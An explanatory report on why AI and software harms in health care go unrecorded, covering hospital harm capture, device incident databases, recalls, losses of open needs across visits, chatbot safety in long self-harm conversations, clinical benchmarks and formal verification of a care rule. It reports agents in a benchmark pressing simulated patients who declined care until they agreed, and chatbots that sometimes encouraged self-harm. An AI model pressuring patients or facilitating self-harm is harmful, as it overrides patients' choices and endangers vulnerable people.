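American hospitals miss about half of the harm that happens to their patients. For *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in July 2025, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) checked whether hospitals knew about harm events that the office had already identified. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* reports that there were 299 such events among 770 patients discharged in October 2018. All the patients had Medicare, the public insurance mainly for people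 over 65.

Open Minds' *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half Of Patient Harm Events Among Medicare Beneficiaries* reports that 46% of the missed events went uncaptured because staff knew about them but did not think of them as harm. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals were no more likely to capture severe harm than temporary harm. Hospitals found the events they did capture mostly through reviews of medical records (54%) and real-time patient monitoring (40%), so incident forms were apparently not the main source.

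Hospitals had investigated 17 of the 48 captured events for which the inspectors had enough information. If those 48 were typical, hospitals both captured and investigated about 18% of harm events. The title of HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* indicates that they also passed few captured events on to states or to CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare.

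These figures cover harm of every kind in 2018, and nobody knows how much of it involved software. But a hospital that doesn't record an injury will not investigate whether software contributed to it.

### Suspecting the software

Even when staff notice a mistake, they may not trace it to the computer. For *Strategies used to detect and mitigate system-related errors over time* (2024), Kinlay, Zheng and colleagues interviewed 25 staff at three Sydney hospitals that used the same brand of record software. The interviews were about errors that would be unlikely or impossible on paper, such as picking the wrong dose from a drop-down menu.

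The informatics staff who maintain the software relied heavily on clinicians to tell them about such errors. "You don't have anything that can alert you," one informatics pharmacist said. But some interviewees thought nurses were badly placed to spot them, because a nurse sees only the recorded prescription and has to work out what the prescriber intended.

Kinlay and colleagues also cite an earlier study of two hospitals, in which researchers found 493 system-related errors, only 13% of which hospital staff had already detected. The interviews come from a single health district and cannot show how often errors go unnoticed, but the 13% comes from a direct search for errors. The software in that study was fairly simple, and an allergy missing from a fluent note is probably harder to spot than a wrong dose.

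Clinicians who suspect the software may still not report it. The reasons Kinlay and colleagues list include fear of blame and the belief that nobody will use the report. They recommend telling staff what changed as a result of their reports. ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, blames complicated reporting systems and a lack of psychological safety. It ranked the use of AI in diagnosis first among its ten main safety concerns for 2026, and poor recognition and reporting of harm fifth, according to TechTarget's *ECRI* (2026).

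### ECRI's survey and its new reporting route

ECRI (2026) published a survey of 124 people, most of them leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. When asked whether they had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was incorrect or misleading, 31% said yes, 34% said no and 35% were unsure. Nine percent said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

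Nine percent of 124 is about 11 people. Even for a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 5% to 15%, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. The 9% is also a share of respondents, not an error rate for outputs, so a safety director who saw one bad note counts the same as one who saw 500.

The survey is better evidence of what safety leaders know than of how often clinical AI makes mistakes. Respondents encountered ambient scribes more often than any other tool (37%), and a scribe in daily use at a large hospital will almost certainly make some mistakes in a year. The 34% who said they had encountered no wrong output probably had not heard about the mistakes, and another 35% were unsure whether they had encountered any.

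With the survey, ECRI announced a new, explicit route for reporting suspected AI errors, wrong outputs and unsafe behaviour, whether or not they reached a patient. The route is part of its Problem Reporting Network, which has taken reports about medical devices since 1972, free of charge and in confidence. ECRI's clinicians and engineers investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a safety risk, ECRI issues a hazard report with recommendations to manufacturers, care providers and regulators.

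ECRI's reporting system is useful because it accepts near misses and covers AI tools as well as devices, so the allergy case would qualify. But reporting is voluntary, and ECRI is not told how many notes each scribe writes, so it can find hazards but cannot calculate how common they are. ECRI says that no central mechanism in health care tracks how often AI tools produce wrong outputs or how often those outputs reach patients.

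### The American device database

When AI counts as a medical device, US law requires manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals to tell the FDA about certain deaths and serious injuries. Manufacturers must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. Reporting is optional for individual clinicians and patients. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE.

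*Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) has the largest count so far, with 1,852 reports for 1,247 AI-enabled devices up to July 2025. That is an average of about 1.5 reports per device over many years, and most devices had none. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, only 36 of 691 devices had any reports. A device with no reports may be safe, little used, or used by people who never report problems.

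A few products account for most of the reports. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. A laboratory system that identifies microbes had 319 and a consumer blood glucose monitor had 275, together 63% of the total. The paper also states that fewer than five devices produced more than 98% of the reports, which conflicts with its own breakdown by product type, where the four largest types add up to 82%. Either way, the database contains very little about sepsis scores or triage tools.

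Many reports lack basic facts, and Babic and colleagues found that reports on AI devices are worse in this respect than reports on devices in general:

| Missing from the report | AI devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

Apparently no one has published a count of the reports that contain too little information to judge the AI's role. The free text is often short, averaging about 120 words, with a minimum of four, in the reports that Li and colleagues analysed. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give a rough indication in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. They found adverse event reports or manufacturers' safety notices for 77 devices, and for 18 of these (23%) at least one report or notice carried the code "insufficient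 information".

The codes that manufacturers choose are not reliable either. Both deaths in Babic and colleagues' data involved users of the glucose monitor, and according to the reports, the device was not to blame. Li and colleagues had a language model read each report and assign new codes. Human reviewers then compared a sample of the disputed codes without knowing which came from the model. When they had a preference, they chose the model's code for the type of event 88% of the time. By the model's coding, the second most common problem was a defective component, such as a faulty ultrasound probe, so many reports about "AI-enabled devices" have nothing to do with AI.

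The TruDi Navigation System shows how little incident reports can establish. Surgeons use it in sinus operations, and its maker added machine learning in 2021. Aaj News' *AI-enhanced medical device faces scrutiny after injury reports* (2026) gives Reuters' figures. In about three years before the change, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. In about four years afterwards, it received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, and at least 10 patients were reportedly injured.

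Two patients who had strokes have sued, alleging that the AI contributed. According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, the system's current owner replied that the reports show only that surgeons were using the system when something went wrong. That is a fair description of what such reports can show. The yearly number of reports rose about ninefold, which is a good reason to investigate but weak evidence about the cause. If surgeons also used the system nine times as often, the number of reports per operation did not change.

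Other countries' databases are even harder to use. In *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026) looked at the databases of 20 regulators and found that most do not mark which devices contain AI. Researchers have to search by name for products they already know.

In March 2026 the FDA launched a single platform for reports on all the products it regulates. AuntMinnie's *FDA moves to quickly replace adverse event reporters* gave May as the planned date for replacing MAUDE. The FDA said its old systems had created "blind spots". Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) points out that the launch did not change the duty to submit reports. The new platform may make reports easier to find, but it will still miss events that nobody reported.

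### Recalls

A recall is stronger evidence than a report, because the manufacturer has accepted that something needs correcting. Ren and colleagues followed 903 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by the end of August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 (4.8%), typically about 15 months after authorisation. The eventual share will be higher, since many of the devices had been on the market only briefly.

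An earlier study, summarised by TechTarget, found that 60 of 950 devices had 182 recalls between them. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls. According to the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the study may have missed some corrections because it excluded software updates that manufacturers had not labelled as recalls. The count would therefore leave out a routine update that fixed a faulty model.

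In the newer study, manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. Problems with how people used a device were associated with a recall rate about three times as high, although the estimate is compatible with anything from no difference to a tenfold difference.

Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no matching adverse event report or safety notice in either database the researchers searched, a finding that gets little attention in the paper. The search may have missed some matches because product names varied. But about half of the recalls seem to have begun with something other than a public report, perhaps the manufacturer's own testing or a direct complaint.

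### Omissions, slow harms and tools outside device law

Incident reports work best for sudden, visible harm. Babic and colleagues describe two reports about a platform that had failed to send emergency heart alerts to the right people. Somebody was expecting those alerts and noticed that they hadn't arrived. Babic and colleagues contrast this failure with a hypothetical triage tool that physicians find useless and ignore, which goes unreported because it doesn't injure anyone on a particular day. A badly calibrated risk score goes unreported for a similar reason, since no single patient's outcome can prove that a prediction of 80% was wrong.

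The food need that the clean-up routine closed would be even harder to report. Suppose the patient takes insulin, runs out of food at the end of the month and collapses with low blood sugar in another town. The emergency physician treats the collapse and advises a lower dose of insulin. The clinic receives a letter about the dose, checks its list of needs and finds it empty. To suspect the software, somebody would have to connect a need recorded months ago, an overnight closure and an admission to a different hospital, and no one person has seen all three.

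In mental health and addiction care, harm caused by software can also look like part of the illness. If software drops a follow-up call to someone who has just left opioid treatment and that person relapses, staff can easily attribute the relapse to the addiction. The inspector general's definition of harm includes a failure to provide needed care, according to Open Minds, but hospitals often use narrower definitions, so even a recognised omission may not count as harm.

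Many of these tools also fall outside the FDA's reporting rules, which apply only to medical devices. A program that matches clients with food banks or summarises a counselling session is usually not a medical device, so its maker has no legal duty to report failures to the FDA. In England, DCB0129 requires makers of health software to handle incidents whether or not the product is a device, but it doesn't create a searchable public record.

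A duty to report would help only partly. Nursing homes failed to report 43% of the falls that caused major injury and hospitalisation among their Medicare residents, according to a September 2025 report listed in HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*. Such falls are far easier to recognise than a failure to offer someone housing.

People who use chatbots on their own are even harder to reach. ECRI named reliance on such chatbots the greatest health technology hazard of 2026, but it addresses its appeal for AI reports to care providers and clinicians. A client who gets dangerous advice from a chatbot between therapy sessions may not tell anyone, and the therapist may not know the client uses one.

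### Failures that nobody thought to test

Incident reports can reveal hazards nobody had imagined. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes this argument for AI in general, citing other fields where government monitoring has revealed unforeseen hazards. Unlike a test case, a report doesn't require anyone to anticipate the hazard, only to see something go wrong.

In one report that Li and colleagues examined, for example, a 78-year-old with a suspected stroke was having an MRI scan and could not understand what staff said. The patient's head kept moving inside the scanning coil. A technician went in to ask the patient to keep still and found that the patient had vomited and was not breathing. Resuscitation failed. According to the report, the coil and the position of the surveillance camera had kept staff from seeing the patient's distress.

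The scanner is on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices, although nothing in the account suggests that AI played a part. No test of its image software would have included this case. The accident required a patient who could not follow instructions, a coil around the head, a badly placed camera and sudden vomiting, so its interaction depth was about four. A single report revealed the combination, but only after a death. The manufacturer had filed that report as an injury, so a search for deaths in the database would have missed it.

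Hospitals can learn more from such cases by reconstructing them locally. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes an AI version of the meetings in which clinicians already discuss deaths and complications. Staff would collect AI-related cases in a standard form, reconstruct what happened, classify the failure and track whether anyone corrected it. The proposal includes near misses and cases where AI's contribution is plausible but uncertain. Including the uncertain cases matters most, because a reporter who must first prove that the software was at fault will usually give up. The proposal would not cover patients' own use of consumer chatbots.

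Hospitals can also use reports to decide where to search, even when staff file only a few, such as the 12 in the Penda Health study. In Sydney, an informatics pharmacist described running queries across the whole record system to check whether a problem formed a consistent pattern. After one complaint from a patient who went hungry, a clinic could similarly search the food needs it had marked as closed.

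## Failures that appear only across visits

A clinic that searched its records for food needs marked as closed would probably find that the clean-up routine caused only some of the losses. Software can also lose an open need when it summarises a record, or close it because somebody sent a referral. Each error can look harmless at the visit where it happens, but the harm comes later, when a clinician relies on what is left in the record.

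### Items lost in a summary

Suppose a patient's potassium is low in March, and the physician writes that this is consistent with the patient's new water tablet. In June a language model summarises the chart for a different physician. Every statement in the summary is true, but it mentions the low potassium and the tablet without the possible connection between them. The second physician prescribes potassium and, because the patient's ankles are swollen, increases the dose of the water tablet.

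Wang, Zhao and Zhao (2026) tested for this kind of loss in *ClinTraceBench*. They turned real hospital patients' records into written dialogues covering several visits. In some dialogues, they inserted a sentence in which a physician linked a finding to a diagnosis. A language model then condensed each dialogue, either into a summary of about 500 tokens (a few hundred words) or into short facts or notes stored in one of two memory systems, which retrieve a few of them for each question.

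Four models were then asked whether the physician had made the link. They recognised none of the 19 inserted links from the summaries and at most one from the memory systems, although the laboratory result itself was usually still present.

None of the nineteen links was found, but with such a small sample the true rate could still be as high as about 15%. The summariser also had no access to the later questions, and instructing it to keep physicians' explanations might help. Still, this is strong evidence that a summary can keep the facts without the reasoning.

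A stored summary also misses everything that happens after a program writes it. When Wang and colleagues inserted the sentence after the summaries and memories had been written, models that relied on them always answered that there was no link. No summariser could avoid this, so a hospital that rebuilds its summaries every night has to show the physician separately what has arrived since the last rebuild.

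### Errors copied into later notes

A client tells a counsellor, "My brother has schizophrenia." The ambient scribe records the illness as the client's, and the counsellor misses the mistake. At each later visit, the software drafts the client's history from the previous note. After five visits, that one error has led to five notes that list schizophrenia as the client's diagnosis, and a new psychiatrist has little reason to doubt them.

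*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a deployment in which 67 of 115 harmful AI recommendations ended up in the final clinical notes. These figures match the outside audit of Penda Health's first AI tool in Kenya. That audit covered 1,469 visits, so harmful advice entered the notes in about one visit in 22. The audit did not count how many later notes repeated the advice.

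### Tasks closed before anyone has done them

A radiologist sees a small spot on a patient's lung and recommends another scan in three months. The software creates a reminder but closes it when the family doctor opens the report, and nobody books the scan.

The same thing can happen to a referral for food. The software sends it, marks the need as met, and never records that the food bank had the wrong telephone number. Similarly, a patient who takes buprenorphine for opioid use disorder might miss an appointment. A telephone agent leaves a voicemail and closes the follow-up task, and the prescription runs out. This gap in treatment can be fatal, because people who stop treatment lose their tolerance to opioids and may return to a dose they can no longer survive.

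In all three cases, the software treats an attempt as a result. Attempts are easy to count because the software logs them. The scan, the food parcel and the next dose depend on other organisations, which may never report back.

Clinics lost track of such tasks long before they had AI, but AI agents also leave work unfinished. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 combinations of models and agent software on 75 administrative tasks in a simulator of 20 health-care applications. In some tasks, the agent sought an insurer's approval for a treatment, and in others it decided such requests for the insurer. In the care-management tasks, it read a patient's chart, contacted the patient and wrote a care plan. In 23.3% of the 5,886 failed attempts, the agent never took a required final action, such as submitting a request.

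That percentage describes agents in a simulator, so a clinic has to measure for itself what share of its real referrals fail. Each month, it could ask the food bank which of the people it referred have received food, and compare the answer with the needs its software has marked as closed.

### Preferences overwritten

Hippocratic AI's telephone agent overwrites its stored memories of a patient when a later call changes them. Suppose a patient says in January that they do not want to go into residential treatment for alcohol use. In March, tired of the subject, they say, "All right, I'll think about it." An agent that updates its memory this way could replace the firm refusal with "open to residential treatment", and nobody reading the stored memories in April would know about the refusal.

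In *χ-Bench*, some agents changed the patient's answer as well as the record of it. When a simulated patient declined a care programme, these agents kept rephrasing and expanding the offer until the patient said yes. Chen, Metelski and colleagues counted 337 such failures, 5.7% of all failures. Only the care-management tasks could produce them, and the count is equal to about 15% of the 2,250 attempts at those tasks.

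A reviewer who checked only whether the patient had consented would approve the case despite the earlier refusal. But people do change their minds, so software shouldn't treat a refusal as permanent. If it keeps the refusal and the later consent, with their dates and the conversation in between, a reviewer can judge whether the patient reconsidered or just gave in.

### Risk flags that expire or lose out to routine work

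Suppose a hospital flags a patient as at risk of suicide after an overdose, and the flag expires after 90 days. The patient's next appointment is on day 100, with a clinician who has never met them and sees no flag.

A risk flag can also stay active without any effect. For example, a nurse has time for 20 calls a day, and the software ranks patients by how soon their tasks are due. A flagged patient with no due date ranks 21st every day, behind people who need a blood pressure check or a repeat prescription. Each day's order looks reasonable, but the nurse never calls the patient.

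OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of serious risk that ChatGPT can use in a later conversation. OpenAI keeps these notes only for a limited time, so one can expire before a person returns in distress. The announcement doesn't specify how long the notes are kept or how often this happens.

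There is good reason to let such notes expire, since one crisis should not follow somebody for life. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), a primer for several sectors, points out that people expect privacy when they disclose suicidal thoughts, but preventing suicide often requires sharing that information. A clinic already holds the patient's record, so a reasonable compromise there is to let a flag expire only after somebody has spoken to the patient.

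### How small losses add up

Let p be the chance that software drops an open item at any one visit. The chance that it drops the item at some point in n visits is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If the software carries 98% of items correctly from one visit to the next, the chance of losing a given item over twelve visits is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 21.5%.

| Chance of loss per visit | Over 4 visits | Over 12 visits | Over 24 visits |
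|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.0% | 5.8% | 11.3% |
| 2% | 7.8% | 21.5% | 38.4% |
| 5% | 18.5% | 46.0% | 70.8% |

If the software drops 2% of open items at each visit, a patient with five open items and twelve visits a year has a 70% chance of losing at least one of them that year. To keep the yearly chance of losing any given item below 1%, the software could drop no more than about one item in 1,200 at each visit. A dashboard that averages over encounters would show a steady 98% retention rate per visit.

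The formula assumes that losses are independent and that every item is equally at risk. Real losses probably cluster. Suppose the software drops 20% of open items at each visit for one patient in ten, perhaps those whose notes are partly in another language, and none for the rest. The overall loss at the first visit is again 2%. After twelve visits it is only 9.3%, because most patients were never at risk, but the affected patients have lost 93% of their items.

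There is some evidence of such clustering in *χ-Bench*, where each agent tried every task three times. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 20.9% of attempts. The table compares its results with what independent attempts at equally hard tasks would produce:

| Result over three attempts | If independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| At least one success | 50.5% | 30.7% |
| Three successes | 0.9% | 9.3% |

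The model tended to succeed or fail on the same tasks each time. If clinical software behaves similarly, the 21.5% overstates the total loss, but the losses fall repeatedly on the same kinds of patient.

The risk can also change from visit to visit. The clean-up routine closed food needs only after the third encounter without a mention of food. A one-visit test would therefore show a loss rate of zero, and the formula would also give zero for twelve visits.

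The calculation also leaves out recovery. If a nurse asks about food at every visit, a patient whose need has disappeared from the record can mention it again. If this restored a quarter of the lost items at each visit, about 7% of items would be missing after twelve visits instead of 21.5%. Asking again therefore helps even if nobody knows why the software loses items, although it relies on patients being willing to repeat themselves.

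### Long conversations about self-harm

Many people now discuss their mental health with general-purpose chatbots, sometimes between sessions with a therapist. These conversations can run to hundreds of messages over months, and a safe first answer is weak evidence that later ones will be safe.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of its safety training might degrade as a conversation grew. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned intent, then give an answer that violated its safeguards many messages later. OpenAI was still researching how to make the model respond safely when someone disclosed suicidal intent in one chat and later started another.

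Independent tests also suggest that the conversation itself can make chatbots less safe. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) tested nine chatbots with simulated users and found that mental-health risk typically built up over several turns. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) ran 32,555 simulated conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots, varying the teenager's replies within the same scenario. When the teenager pushed back on an answer, chatbots without instructions about teenagers failed 10 to 12 percentage points more often on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse.

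*DistressBench* (2026) tested 25 models on conversations about suicide and self-harm that clinicians and crisis counsellors had written. The models scored 74.2% on single messages and 68.5% on longer exchanges. The gap may have several causes. The longer cases could simply be harder, and the clinicians' ratings of individual turns were too inconsistent to explain the gap.

Its most important finding is that in 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, the model left out at least one action that the clinicians had specified, such as naming a particular crisis service. Many of these answers would pass a check for harmful statements.

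Simulated users may behave differently from real ones, but real transcripts are scarce. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found 69 messages in which people expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred the person to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9% (about seven). The study focused on delusional spirals, so these figures are a poor estimate for chatbot users in general.

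Newer models are much safer. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, published tests of 77 model variants in more than 50,000 simulated conversations with people in crisis. Recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. The newest ones reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for older models such as GPT-4o. The newer models still had trouble with less obvious cases, such as a request for a story about suicide that seemed to be about the user.

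OpenAI's own figures also show progress. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that the company's newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses during long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. But by the same compounding calculation, if failures were independent, a 40-response conversation would have a 33% chance of including at least one policy violation. Many of these violations may be minor. If failures cluster, fewer conversations would be affected, but some could contain several failures.

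All these tests mainly measure what happens within a single conversation. There is much less evidence about what happens across separate conversations, and the most direct comes from OpenAI's tests of its safety summaries. On the ChatGPT model that was the default in May 2026, the rate of safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI's announcement gives no absolute rates, so this could mean a rise from 30% to 42%, which would leave 58% of responses unsafe, or from 70% to 97%, which would leave 3% unsafe.

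Neither a chatbot company nor a therapist can see the whole course of a person's care. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old American who died by suicide in February 2025. Her therapist did not know that she was suicidal. Months later, her best friend found nearly 1,800 pages of ChatGPT conversations on her laptop, in which the woman had described her inner struggles. The case does not show whether a different response would have saved her. But even a careful review of her therapist's notes could not have found the warnings, because they were in conversations the therapist had never seen.

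### Right diagnoses reached by unsafe routes

Even within one hospital stay, a correct final diagnosis can hide an earlier dangerous decision. Suppose a patient arrives with chest pain and the first tests are unclear. An AI system recommends sending the patient home with antacids. The treating physicians keep the patient in, and the next day's blood test shows a heart attack. The system now gives the correct diagnosis, so an evaluation that scores only the final answer gives it a perfect score.

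*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, published in November 2026, measured how often this happens. Chen, Jiang and colleagues used 300 cases: 96 admissions to the cardiology department of a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 cardiology admissions from an American database, and 108 written cases from several specialties. For the hospital admissions, they worked out the day each piece of evidence became available. They replayed each stay, stopping at every day with new results, before the real clinicians had acted on them.

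At each stop, the AI system received only the evidence so far and its own earlier decisions, not the real clinicians' thoughts or plans. It had to recommend tests and treatment and advise whether the patient should stay. At the last stop, it also gave a final diagnosis.

Reviewers rated every decision's potential harm from 0 (none) to 3 (severe) and separately judged whether it was medically acceptable. Each decision received the harm rating of its most dangerous element, including omissions. Decisions rated 2 or higher counted as potentially unsafe.

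The reviewers knew the patient's final diagnosis, which created a risk of hindsight bias. The language-model judge that rated all the decisions therefore had explicit rules to judge each decision on the evidence available at the time, accept any defensible alternative, and not penalise a system for missing a diagnosis that the evidence did not yet support. In the chest-pain example, failing to diagnose a heart attack on the first day would be acceptable, but sending the patient home would be unacceptable because unexplained chest pain needs observation whatever the next test shows.

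Three annotators with clinical backgrounds independently rated the decisions in a sample of 300 replayed cases, and senior physicians settled the larger disagreements. The researchers used these human ratings to calculate the results:

| Source of cases | Correct final diagnoses with a potentially unsafe decision on the way | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese hospital | 55.2% | 42.9% to 66.9% |
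| American database | 76.2% | 59.5% to 87.5% |
| Written cases | 39.6% | 25.8% to 55.3% |

The three rates are not directly comparable because the researchers tested seven AI systems on the Chinese cases, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but only four, all of which they could host themselves, on the other two sets. GPT-5.6 Sol gave an acceptable final diagnosis in 91.6% of the Chinese cases. In 35.2% of those, it still made a potentially unsafe decision before reaching the diagnosis, though this rate is well below the average for all systems.

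The most common failure in the Chinese cases was leaving out an urgent action. The share of potentially unsafe decisions also rose during the stay, from 23% at admission to 29% at the last decision before discharge.

These figures depend heavily on what clinicians count as harm. When ten annotators rated the same 50 errors, they agreed on whether the potential harm was at least moderate barely more often than expected by chance (a kappa of 0.16). The language-model judge rated 50% of all decisions as potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% under the human standard. No patient received the AI's recommendations, so the ratings describe foreseeable harm rather than injuries.

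Chen, Jiang and colleagues then tested whether feedback made the systems safer. They went back to a system's first error and let the system continue from there under different conditions. In one, it was told only that its decision had been rejected and that it should reconsider. In another, it received an explanation of the problem and the correct action.

| Result over the next two stops | Rejection only | Explained correction |
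|---|---|---|
| The system no longer made the error at the next stop | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| A new, unrelated unsafe problem appeared | 19.7% | 30.2% |

Explained corrections worked much better on the original error but led to more new problems. One likely reason is that the systems kept following a correction after the evidence had changed. For example, a physician might tell the system on Monday to start a blood thinner, and a test on Tuesday might show that the patient is bleeding. The correction was right on Monday, but repeating it on Tuesday could kill the patient. A reviewer who checked only whether the system had accepted the correction would count the repeated advice as a success.

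Each replay covers a single admission or written case, not a series of visits. The system always had the full evidence from earlier in the stay, and nobody summarised it or handed it to another clinic. The study is good evidence that checking final answers misses dangerous steps, but it doesn't measure how often software loses information between visits.

### What the longitudinal benchmarks measure

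Several new benchmarks test AI on long histories or long tasks. *ClinTraceBench* has 6,271 questions about 385 patients, each with at least two hospital admissions. Wang and colleagues gave four models the same questions with different versions of the history:

| What the model could read | Correct answers, range over four models |
|---|---|
| The whole history | 63% to 71% |
| The five visits that best matched the question | 60% to 70% |
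| A table with a row for each encounter | 58% to 60% |
| Notes from a memory system | 51% to 56% |
| A short summary | 46% to 50% |
| The latest visit only | 42% to 47% |
| Nothing | 8% to 33% |

On these questions, a short summary was only slightly better than the latest visit alone. No format was best for everything. The table gave the most accurate answers about single laboratory values, and models that read the whole history more often answered questions that had no answer in the record. About a quarter of the questions were of this kind. The models correctly declined to answer 88% to 99% of them with only the latest visit, compared with 70% to 91% with the whole history.

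The models were poor at following changes over several visits. Even with the whole history, they correctly described the direction and size of a laboratory trend only 26% to 47% of the time. A slow loss of kidney function would appear as this kind of trend.

Software tools seem to help with this. *ESL-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 synthetic people, each with one to five years of data from wearable devices, medical examinations and life events, and 100 questions about each person. Models that could query the data with software tools answered 71% to 95% of the trend questions correctly. The comparison between the two benchmarks is rough because they use different questions and data. Still, a program that calculates a trend is likely to be more reliable than a model that reads pages of text.

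The best system in *ESL-Bench*, Google's Gemini 3 Flash with tools, answered 62.9% of all questions correctly. A memory system that retrieved stored passages scored below 38% in every version. All systems scored only 15% to 31% when they had to explain why something had changed. Li, Liu and colleagues describe a typical error in which a model had to compare a person's heart rate before and during an event. It counted the "before" period back from the end of the event instead of the start, so the two periods overlapped.

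*χ-Bench* measures whether agents complete work, and its scores are much lower. The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the company's Claude Code software, completed 28.0% of tasks and succeeded in all three attempts on only 18.7%. When one agent acted for the clinic and another for the insurer, they completed none of 23 cases, although the clinic's agent alone had completed 30.4%.

Agents did even worse with several cases at once. When two agents each had all 25 tasks of one type in a single session, which is closer to a care manager's normal workload, their average success rate fell from about 23% to 3.8%. They opened many cases, saved partial work and finished few. One had to condense its working memory several times, but the other had room for the whole session and completed about as few cases, so more memory alone would probably not solve the problem.

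Models released since these tests probably score higher. Higher scores would still leave the main gap, because none of the three benchmarks tests whether a need recorded at one visit is met at a later one. *χ-Bench* ends when the agent finishes the case. *ClinTraceBench* and *ESL-Bench* use questions about specific details in the history, but a physician who has never heard of a patient's food need will not ask about it. The software has to raise the need unprompted, and a model could score 100% on both question sets without ever doing so.

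## Formal verification of care rules, compared with routine methods

Test suites, audits and benchmarks cover only some of the histories a patient could have, while formal verification covers all of them, but only within a simplified model of the software. A program called a solver either proves that a rule holds for every input and every sequence of events in the model, or produces a counterexample, a specific case that breaks the rule. Chip designers have used the method for decades. In care, it suits rules that someone can state exactly, such as that software must not mark a patient's need for food as closed before the patient has received food.

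### Checking one rule step by step

In words, the rule is: "Once a patient reports a lack of food, the need stays open until the food bank confirms a delivery." Temporal logic is a notation for statements about the order of events. In this notation, the rule becomes

G (reported → (open W delivered))

G means "at every point in the patient's history", the arrow means "if … then", and W means "weak until". *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) defines both W and the ordinary "until", written U. "Open U delivered" means that a delivery happens at some point and the need is open at every point before it. "Open W delivered" is also true if no delivery ever happens, provided the need stays open to the end. The weak version is a safety property, while the ordinary one adds the liveness property that food eventually arrives. Software can guarantee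 only the weak version, because it can't make a food bank deliver.

Next, someone describes the software as a state machine, which is a list of possible situations and the events that lead from one to another. This model needs only three kinds of event:

| Event | Effect |
|---|---|
| The patient reports a lack of food | The need opens and the count of contacts without a mention of food returns to 0 |
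| The food bank confirms a delivery | The need closes |
| Any other contact | The count rises by 1; at 3, the clean-up routine closes the need |

The record shows only that a need is "closed", so the model also includes whether a delivery came first. This gives six possible situations: no need, an open need with a count of 0, 1 or 2, a closed need after a delivery, and a closed need without one, which the rule forbids.

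Let s₀ be the situation before the first contact, and s₁, s₂ and so on the situations after each contact. I(s₀) means that the patient starts with no food need, T(s, s′) that one contact can lead from s to s′, and B(s) that the need is closed without a delivery. A violation within k contacts exists if some choice of situations makes this whole formula true:

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (B(s₁) ∨ … ∨ B(sₖ))

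The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". A satisfiability solver searches for a choice of true-or-false values that makes the whole formula true. It tries a value, works out what follows, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. It also stores the combination of values that caused the contradiction, so it doesn't try it again. This lets it rule out billions of possibilities without checking each one. A satisfiability-modulo-theories (SMT) solver can also handle numbers, such as ages, doses and counts.

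For k = 1, 2 or 3, the formula has no solution, so no violation is possible within three contacts. For k = 4, the solver finds one:

| Contact | Event | Need | Count | Delivery confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patient reports a lack of food | Open | 0 | No |
| 2 | Other contact | Open | 1 | No |
| 3 | Other contact | Open | 2 | No |
| 4 | Other contact | Closed | 3 | No |

This table is the counterexample. In the last row the need is closed without a delivery, and the count shows that the clean-up routine closed it. A tester can enter the same four contacts in a copy of the record system to confirm that the real software also fails.

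Random testing would have found this fault too, since one in 81 sequences of four such events triggers it. The solver is more useful after the programmers repair the routine, for example by making it close a need only after a confirmed delivery. The search above, called bounded model checking, covers histories only up to the chosen length. If it finds no violation in 40 contacts, the 41st could still break the rule.

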